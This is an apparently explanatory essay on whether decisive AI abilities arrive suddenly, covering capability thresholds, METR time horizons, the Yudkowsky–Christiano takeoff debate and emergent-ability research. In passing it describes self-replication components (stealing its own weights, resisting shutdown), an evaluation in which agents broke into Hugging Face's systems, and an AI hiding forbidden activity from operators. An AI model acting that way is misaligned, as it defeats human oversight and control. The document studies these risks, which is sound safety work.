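# Do Decisive AI Abilities Arrive Suddenly? Autonomous Replication, Independent Research and Long-Horizon Planning

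## What a capability threshold is

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop. It acts, takes in the result and acts again until it finishes the job or runs out of its budget. Researchers disagree about whether the most consequential abilities of such agents will arrive gradually, with plenty of weaker versions to study first, or suddenly, during a short stretch of otherwise ordinary progress.

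If a job has 100 steps and any single mistake spoils the result, an agent that gets 95% of steps right will finish it about once in 170 attempts. At 98% it finishes about one time in eight, and at 99.5% about three times in five. Someone who only checked whether the job was finished would see a useless agent become a useful one, even though its accuracy on each step had improved only slightly.

A capability threshold is a level of underlying skill around which a small further gain greatly changes what a system can accomplish. Underlying skill here means how well the system does the small steps that make up larger tasks. The arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents sometimes do correct their mistakes, and much of the dispute is about how often.

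### Three meanings of "sudden"

People use "threshold" for three different events, and much of the argument uses evidence about one of them to dispute a claim about another.

The simplest way an ability can arrive suddenly is through a jump in the underlying skill, where a new model is far better at the small steps than earlier models suggested it would be. Researchers call this a discontinuity and usually express its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. To look for one, they take a score that is available for many successive models, fit a line to the older models' results and check how far above it the newest model is.

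*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test for a jump in the speed of progress. It builds on the safety policies of three AI companies, each of which describes an acceleration that would call for extra precautions. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is only a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Anterola and colleagues thought all three companies could accept a minimum threshold of progress at five times the old trend for at least three months.

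They then applied their test to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Mythos scored 16 points higher than an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, roughly 2.7 times the baseline rate of about 16. This marked acceleration still falls well short of the proposed line. The index is also only a proxy for underlying skill, although Anterola and colleagues point out that their test requires the speed of change and not an exact measure of the level.

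Skill can also rise smoothly while success on a whole task rises sharply, as in the 100-step job. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the simplest version of this idea. Each model has a hidden score that rises smoothly with its size, and a model counts as "able" once its score passes a fixed threshold. Ability then jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, even though the score doesn't jump. Grouping easy and hard tasks together can produce a similar false jump. The recommended check is to give partial credit where possible, instead of marking pass or fail, and to look at tasks of different difficulty separately. Evidence for this kind of suddenness would therefore be two curves for the same models, one showing skill at the steps rising gradually and the other showing success at the whole task rising steeply.

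Such an abrupt change is sometimes only an artefact of marking. But for some tasks the pass mark is part of the task itself, such as whether the program runs or the money arrives in the account. Giving partial credit for a nearly successful break-in doesn't change the outcome for the attacker or the defender.

One case fits neither description well. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The jump came from a change in how people used the models. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

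Finally, the consequences of a capability may jump even if its success rate rises smoothly. Suppose that each running copy of a self-copying program sets up, on average, 0.9 further copies before someone shuts it down. The population dies out. At 1.1 it grows exponentially until something else limits it, although the program's success rate has barely changed. Business decisions can have the same effect. A firm might ignore an agent that finishes seven jobs in ten, because checking its work costs more than it saves, but hand a whole department's work to an agent that finishes nine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes an economy-wide version, in which firms adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes substantially without a dramatic jump in capability. Test scores cannot settle whether such a jump in consequences has happened.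 Evidence for one would be an abrupt rise in, for example, the number of copies running without an owner or the share of research that machines carry out, while success rates keep to their earlier trend.

The consequences of AI could jump even if test scores rise smoothly, so a month of alarming news is not proof that any model's skill jumped.

### The three abilities in dispute

**Autonomous replication** is the ability of an AI system to obtain resources, set up working copies of itself and keep them running without human help. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from a British government body, divides it into four parts. The system must get hold of its own weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model), install itself on other computers, find the money or computing power to run the copies, and hold on to those machines while people try to take them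 back. The Institute thinks the results could range from a stubborn nuisance, like a bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. The ability is decisive because it may be especially hard to reverse. A company can switch off a program on its own servers, but it has no single way to shut down copies that are scattered over many rented machines and can each make more.

RepliBench consists of component tests, which each examine one step of an ability in isolation. In an end-to-end test, an agent must complete the whole chain in one run. According to the Institute, a model that cannot do all the parts probably cannot replicate, but one that passes every part may still fail at the whole. The 100-step job shows one way that could happen.

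**Independent machine-learning research** means doing an AI researcher's work competently and without a person in charge: choosing what to try, writing the code, running the experiment and judging what the result is worth. People single this ability out because systems that improve AI produce better systems, which may then improve AI faster and bring every other ability sooner. Anterola and colleagues worry in particular that defences against misuse would fall behind.

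Even people who take the feedback seriously are unsure how strong it would be. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill gave a best guess that once AI fully automates AI research and development, one year might bring three to five years of progress at current rates. He also gave a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger explosion. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record on questions of all kinds. One reason for doubt is that testing an idea in a large experiment takes a long time, however quickly someone comes up with the idea.

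**Long-horizon planning** is carrying out a plan over weeks or months, which includes keeping track of what is done and changing course when something fails. The other two abilities seem to need it, because completing a research project takes a long time, and so does paying for machines while staying out of human reach. It also matters directly for human control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control. One main reason was that agents failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. But they also noted that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this reason for reassurance would not hold indefinitely, and nobody knew how long it would last.

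### How researchers measure agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, so that researchers can compare systems. A score may not predict how useful or dangerous a system is outside the test. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark but may still be unable to build working software. A human baseline is the performance of people on the same tasks, which helps researchers interpret a system's score.

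The most important measure in this dispute is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. It comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current figures. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs agents on the tasks and fits a curve to the results. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

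This number measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can be left running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The number also doesn't imply even odds on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task, in METR's sense, is closer to debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier work.

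The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The people who set the baselines also start without prior context, as a new employee would. An eight-hour horizon therefore falls somewhat short of a day of an experienced professional's work, and far short of all professional work.

A more serious limitation for anyone interested in plans that last for weeks is that the measurements become unreliable well before that length. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

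### Why the answer matters

Whether a threshold comes as a surprise depends partly on what people measure. A tester who gave the 95% agent fifty attempts at the 100-step job would see no success about three times in four, and might reasonably report that the ability was absent. Measuring the agent's success on individual steps would show how close it was. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can entrench useless measures by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting for proof. A steeper threshold leaves governments less time between acting too early and acting too late.

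The other is whether work on today's models carries over to the next ones. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, reviewed the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable systems, and it left open whether safeguards designed today will work on agents that can understand and plan around them.

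Those who hold the threshold view generally accept that underlying skill has risen steadily, and many expect that to continue. They claim that the abilities that would change the strategic situation are close to yes-or-no matters, such as whether a system can keep itself running while people try to stop it. The answer can change from no to yes over a short period of steady progress. Since the three abilities depend on much the same general skill, several might arrive close together.

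Those who hold the gradual view point to measurements in which agents have gradually mastered longer and harder tasks. They expect partial, clumsy versions of each ability to appear first and fail visibly, which would give people time to adapt. Gradual progress can still be fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* takes a 2018 account by the researcher Paul Christiano as the model of this position, and he expects progress to accelerate dramatically but continuously. A separate camp thinks lasting bottlenecks will hold progress back, whatever AI contributes to research.

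Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity gets only one attempt at making a superhuman AI safe. Clara Collier answered in *More Was Possible* (2025) that people will have more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply defending the book, grants that weaker systems are worth learning from. But it argues that a weak system's failed attempt to seize power gives nobody experience with a system strong enough to succeed, and that present work is therefore relevant but insufficient.

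In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier wrote that there may be a wide range in which AI systems surpass human experts but still cannot defeat everyone else, and that what happens in that range depends on how people respond. Collier also objected that Sable, the book's fictional AI, gains the ability and the wish to escape overnight, which looks like a discontinuity. Another commenter replied that Sable had the same general abilities as before, and that the only new things were their degree and a few fairly general improvements humans had made to its algorithms. The commenter was talking about Sable's underlying skill, while Collier was talking largely about what Sable could suddenly do with it.

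## Arguments from analogy and from the history of technology

The case for thresholds predates today's AI agents. Its supporters drew on nuclear physics, human evolution and inventions that hardly worked and then suddenly worked well. Much of the debate over these comparisons took place in a September 2021 online chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky had just objected, almost paragraph by paragraph, to Christiano's 2018 essay on the speed of AI progress.

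Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be obvious. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until an AI system strong enough to end the human economy appeared. Their positions were closer than the tone of their debate suggests. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate, that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

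### The chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if the factor is below one and grows if it is above one. Adding a little uranium moves the factor smoothly from below one to above it. The individual collisions stay the same, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

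Applying this to AI requires two premises. The effects of AI must feed back on themselves, as they do when AI systems help to build better AI systems, and the strength of that feedback must rise smoothly with underlying skill. If both hold, ordinary progress can carry the feedback past a factor of one and completely change the outcome. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to very different outcomes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction at 0.999 has shrunk about 22,000-fold, while one at 1.001 has grown by about as much. The mediocre system may well come before the great one, but perhaps by five days rather than five years.

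In AI, the multiplication factor for autonomous replication would be the number of further copies each running copy produces, as described earlier. For research, it would be something like the size of the next improvement that each improvement makes possible, which is much harder to measure. Long-horizon planning has no obvious equivalent, because finishing one plan doesn't produce more plans. In the chat, Yudkowsky described the decisive system as the first to keep improving with more computing power, the first to reach "the real core of generality", or the first to pass a factor of one, but only the last of these is a chain reaction.

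Christiano accepted that the feedback loop exists but disputed that it would produce a sudden jump. He expected AI at some point to double the pace of the whole field, including both people and machines, then perhaps to double it again six months later and again three months after that. He argued that if a system could achieve runaway improvement in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of the arguments by the research group AI Impacts, adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate. The group would change its mind if there were a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if models built on measured relationships pointed to one.

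The physics also gives less support to an unannounced threshold than the comparison suggests, because an engineer with a neutron counter can see the threshold approaching. One starting neutron leads to a chain of 10 neutrons on average at a multiplication factor of 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and 1,000 at 0.999. AI has no agreed equivalent measure. When Christiano asked whether one could measure how fast AI researchers improve their systems, Yudkowsky answered, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

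Nuclear weapons were a sudden advance. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) equates this jump to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the chain reaction explains only part of the jump. Katja Grace, who led that work, lists several other possible causes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020): a new source of energy, a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the fact that scientists understood the possibility only after it was already well worth pursuing. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* also calls it a mistake to credit the suddenness entirely to the physics, since producing enough uranium and plutonium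 was a large part of the problem. One commenter there objected that people can make almost any historical jump disappear by choosing a convenient measure and period.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts, and our ancestors' brains grew in small steps. Yet humans have been to the moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that intelligence has at least one threshold, and they think AI can probably cross one too.

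Yudkowsky had argued more sharply in 2021 that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact. On this account, the important difference is generality. Selection for chipping flint and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could also, much later, design a nuclear plant, so a modest change to a chimpanzee-like mind can make many fields accessible at once. Alexander adds that the number of neurons rises about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and about fourfold again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to anything like civilisation.

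However, brain size is a poor guide to where AI might have its own threshold. According to the supplement, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. An unofficial estimate puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion. Yudkowsky and Soares cite these figures to show how quickly AI can grow by a factor of three or four. But the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 amounts to about five quadruplings, and none of them opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

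Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at. A chimpanzee gains nothing from being slightly better at science. Evolution does not favor traits because they will help distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a great deal. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once such skills became advantageous, they improved fast. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should find the same kind of change early and benefit from it gradually.

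Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When the boss opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would never have missed such an easy gain. AI Impacts infers that selecting directly for human-like success should at some point produce a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that resembles a human but is somewhat less capable.

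Yudkowsky thought this was an argument from ignorance. He argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, it came across a small change with very wide effects, so such changes exist and AI developers might come across one too. He complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and then found reasons to set the exceptions aside. But he granted that generality should develop at least somewhat differently when people are trying to produce it. This is a substantial concession, because it leaves the chimpanzee case as proof that such a leap can happen but not as evidence of how often deliberate development would produce one.

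In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply, which he named the "changing selection pressures argument". The reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes, meaning those that a fairly short period of direct selection could bring about, would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Ngo gave this a 50% probability. The second is that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he gave 30%.

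Ngo considered three reasons why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not directly select for it, 15% to culture being too complex for them to acquire, and 40% to culture not being much use to an animal until its other mental skills are nearly human. The third explanation would support the threshold view, because the jump would then come from the nature of the skills and not from what evolution happened to select for. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small gain in memory or attention can therefore greatly increase what a group retains, although this arithmetic alone produces a steepening curve and not a sharp break.

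Ngo was more doubtful that people would avoid evolution's oversights. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. Ngo also suspected that someone who watched chimpanzees but had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for them. Computing power also keeps growing, and if a good idea is worth more when there is more computing power to use it on, then finding the idea late produces a bigger jump. Developers may also be unable to train directly for the skills they want. They may instead train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the rest follows, which would put them in much the same position as evolution.

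Ngo concluded that Christiano's argument was plausible but "far from fully convincing". One commenter multiplied Ngo's figures, got an 85% chance that the argument fails, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that he was by then rebutting a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that so far into a debate it is easy to lose sight of most of what matters. This seems right, and it applies to much of the literature on chimpanzees.

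Another commenter objected that Ngo had made too much of how clever developers are. The commenter argued that what developers select for matters instead, and that even clumsy developers should get continuous progress if they judge systems by their usefulness. This is a good argument for gradual progress in machine-learning research, which AI companies want and work on directly, but a much weaker one for autonomous replication. An ability to survive without an owner could be a by-product of training agents to write code and operate computers. Christiano himself wrote that features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time".

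Accumulated culture is another explanation for the human jump. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that before culture, animals learned a great deal during their lives but passed on almost nothing except their genes. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated over generations. If so, the jump came from removing a bottleneck peculiar to evolution, and it is weak evidence about larger or better artificial minds. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of this evolutionary history misleading. Some animals do pass on skills, so the claim that learning died with each generation is too strong.

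Even a more modest version of the cultural explanation weakens the analogy. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing from the start, so they already have much of what made the difference for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in the supplement that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI for this reason. They suggest instead that AI may be missing something humans had all along, such as good long-term memory.

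### The missing piece

This version of the threshold argument assumes that a general ability needs several faculties, and that none of them is useful until all of them are good enough. Current AI is strong in most of them and weak in one or two, so the whole ability should appear at once when a developer fixes the last weakness. In the supplement, the leading candidates for the missing faculty are memory and the ability to keep learning, but Yudkowsky and Soares say there could be a dozen others.

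Suppose, for example, that an agent is only as good as its worst faculty, and that nine of its ten faculties score 95 while its memory scores 10. The agent performs at 10, and improving any of the other nine doesn't help. Performance jumps to 95 if memory does, but rises by only ten points a year if memory improves at that rate. The argument therefore also depends on the lagging faculty improving quickly, a premise its supporters often leave unstated.

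Yudkowsky thought the history of technology was full of cases where the last piece made a large difference. In his view, a precursor can contain 19 of the 20 insights needed and still have far less than 95% of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and got 10% of its transactions.

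Christiano agreed that an individual AI project may suddenly start working when someone learns the right trick. He did not expect this of the best systems in the world, because their developers have already found the easy gains. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, seemed to him to be a case of a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led. Even so, he thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected that no one would be able to get that far ahead with trillions of dollars going into AI.

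Yudkowsky answered that heavy investment in AI in general need not mean heavy investment in the particular approach that matters. Companies were investing billions in software when a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo. The disagreement therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers explore the alternatives, and neither man had much evidence about that. Research spending also does not prevent a sudden jump from an improvement that nobody has thought of.

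The payoff from an ability can also jump at a threshold, even when every underlying skill improves smoothly. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that get steadily better until one can reach the next island. Yudkowsky's example was an AI system learning to conceal what it is doing. While it can hide only 95% of its activity, it has good reason to do nothing forbidden, because its operators would catch it. That reason disappears once it is sure it can hide everything, so its behaviour may change abruptly after a small gain in skill.

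AI Impacts replies that large payoffs attract effort in advance. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets flew just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, since the better gun would also cost far more. This argument is reasonable for products, but it offers little reassurance about concealment, because no customer is paying for it.

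### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts has made the most systematic attempt to get beyond individual examples. It gathered 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct, and checked each for discontinuities. If a quantity has been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

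Ten events clearly put some trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, but the group had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so that share is closer to an upper limit than an average. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year. The two AI trends, chess ratings and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, had no jumps of even ten years.

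AI Impacts argues from this sort of evidence that one should not expect a large jump near human-level AI, because large jumps are rare in technology and nobody has given a convincing reason why AI should be different, though it calls this an open question. The review relied on only about five verified examples, however, and after the larger search Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend. They also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress, so one jump may be a warning that more fast progress will follow.

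Two of Grace's cases closely resemble the threshold argument. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range for years, but they could not make transatlantic travel faster until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest regular liner. Intercontinental missiles brought a similar jump in 1957, cutting the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so any missile with enough range to cross an ocean has to be extremely fast. Grace notes that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this jump.

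AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, which is a weakness when applied to AI because AI has been progressing very quickly. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a more than 100,000-fold increase. An overnight jump from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks would equal only 28 months of progress. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate discontinuity, but it could matter a great deal to anyone responsible for keeping agents under control.

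AI Impacts also considers whether AI might "start high", meaning that the first system of a new kind might already be very powerful. The first aeroplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide, and aeroplanes did not have to start at the width of an atom and grow from there. AI Impacts replies that this happens with unimportant features. It argues that if a new machine suddenly did something economically important, some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would also jump, and such jumps are rare. The group would take the argument for starting high more seriously if someone found a counterexample, or showed that technologies that became valuable tended to start high.

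A related argument is that a machine must be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person, and by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. A self-driving car safe enough to sell may be vastly better than any driver at noticing bicycles, so cyclists could abruptly become safer. AI Impacts replies that one kind of system often replaces another without causing a large jump, partly because people use the new tool for what it does well and do the rest themselves. It admits that this doesn't work for every skill. For example, a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that drives badly. The group would change its mind if it saw evidence of overlooked jumps in other industries or a specific reason to expect the effect in AI.

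AI Impacts would want to know whether individual humans greatly exceed apes on particular mental abilities, whether evolution could have been selecting for those abilities, and how much of human success comes from individual intelligence rather than from sharing inventions. Better evidence on these questions could make the chimpanzee argument compelling, but more examples of fast or slow inventions probably would not. Alexander warns of "reference class tennis", in which one side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, the other compares it to the atomic bomb, and each can keep finding comparisons that suit it.

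### A smooth curve and an unknown threshold

By 2025, defenders of thresholds had to account for a smooth trend in AI itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in the supplement that METR's measure of task length has followed a roughly exponential curve, but deny that this is reassuring. They compare it to bacteria that double every hour, which take a day or two to become visible in a dish and then cover it within hours. More importantly for their argument, the smooth curve could still lead to a sudden change in consequences, as in a chain reaction.

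Yudkowsky and Soares still think AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds, but their main claim no longer depends on it. That claim, that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans. Thresholds affect how soon people must act. Yudkowsky and Soares write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to go the rest of the way.

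This makes the position more modest and also harder to test. If smooth progress is what one would expect to see before a threshold, years of it are only weak evidence against the position. Christiano made a similar complaint in 2021. He wanted Yudkowsky to say in advance what he expected to see, or stop claiming that events had proved him right. They later agreed on a bet about AI and mathematics, but found no timely test of the "core of generality".

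Chain reactions, human evolution and the first transatlantic flight show that steady improvement can have abrupt results, but not where a threshold for AI lies or whether one is still ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that without knowing what changed in human brains, nobody can look at a modern AI system and judge how far it is from the same point. The missile case was predictable because engineers knew how fast rockets were improving and how wide the ocean was. Researchers can now measure how fast AI agents are improving, but nobody yet knows how much improvement is needed for replication, research or planning over months.

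## The mathematics of long tasks: how small errors add up

According to the threshold view, a small gain in skill can suddenly make an agent able to complete a long task. The simplest explanation is that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply, as in the 100-step job described earlier. On the same assumptions, an agent that gets each step right with probability p gets the first two right with probability p × p, and all N steps right with probability p^N.

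Here is what that gives for a task of 500 steps, along with the length of task the same agent would finish half the time:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of finishing 500 steps | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 8% | 138 |
| 99.8% | 37% | 346 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 693 |

Less than one percentage point of per-step accuracy separates an agent that almost never finishes the 500 steps from one that usually does. The last column shows the task length each of the same four agents finishes half the time, and nothing in it looks sudden. That length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the length grows exponentially, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

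By the same formula, an agent must cut its error rate about 22-fold, or halve it about four and a half times, to go from 10% to 90% success on a task. This is true whether the task has 50 steps or 50,000, so longer tasks come within reach later but no more abruptly. If error rates halve every seven months, in line with the doubling in task length that METR reported, the rise takes about 31 months. If they halve every four months, it takes about 18. Compounding can therefore turn steady progress into a fairly quick rise, but an overnight change would need some other cause.

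### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this arithmetic before anyone measured agents on long tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was a test of short sums. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Another was Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

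*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most sudden jumps in measured ability came from how answers were scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, its chance of getting all five right is roughly p^5, which stays low for a long time as p rises and then climbs. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. If the best wrong option stays at 25%, a slightly better model that raises the right option from 24% to 26% moves the score on that question from zero to one.

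Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted roughly how many digits were wrong, instead of asking whether the whole answer was right, the sudden rise became smooth. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that two strict scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, too, by choosing a strict enough score.

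Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match marking could make small compounding gains look like a jump. But they didn't think this fully explained the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where errors can't build up over a long answer.

Strict marking explains many of the famous jumps but, judging by later work, probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On two large sets of exam questions, scores started to improve only once loss fell below a certain level, and this remained true under two continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that jumps remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-English translation whichever measure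 is used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, their result mainly helps forecasters, who can predict the ability by counting correct digits. But a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of measure also depends on what counts as mastering the task. For an all-or-nothing job such as setting up a working copy on a new server, success really does rise steeply, however smoothly step accuracy improves.

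### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. He supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is always the same if it hasn't failed yet. The minutes are minutes of human working time. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

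S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. This is p^N again, with minutes in place of steps, and h acts like the half-life of a radioactive material. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

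The model also gives the horizon at any other success rate. If an agent's 50% horizon is four hours, its 80% horizon is about 1.3 hours (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long) and its 99% horizon is about 3.5 minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. This delay matters because some tasks need success rates of 98% or more before they are worth automating, as METR (2026) notes in a list of the measure's limitations.

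Ord's evidence for a constant hazard was suggestive. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant hazard predicts 0.32. The human results fitted less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but the correct figure is 0.4%, because 12 hours is three doublings of 1.5 and each doubling squares the success rate. Humans therefore beat the prediction by much more than he said. He suggested that people might be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

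### Bad luck or hard tasks

A constant hazard implies that failure is mostly luck, but METR's results for GPT-5 don't fit this idea well. Under Ord's formula, GPT-5's chance of success on tasks near its time horizon would be between about 40% and 63%. METR normally runs each task six times, and with those odds, all six runs would end the same way on only about 3% to 7% of tasks. METR found that the runs all ended the same way on about two-thirds of these tasks, so the tasks must differ a great deal in how hard they are for the model, even when they take people about the same time.

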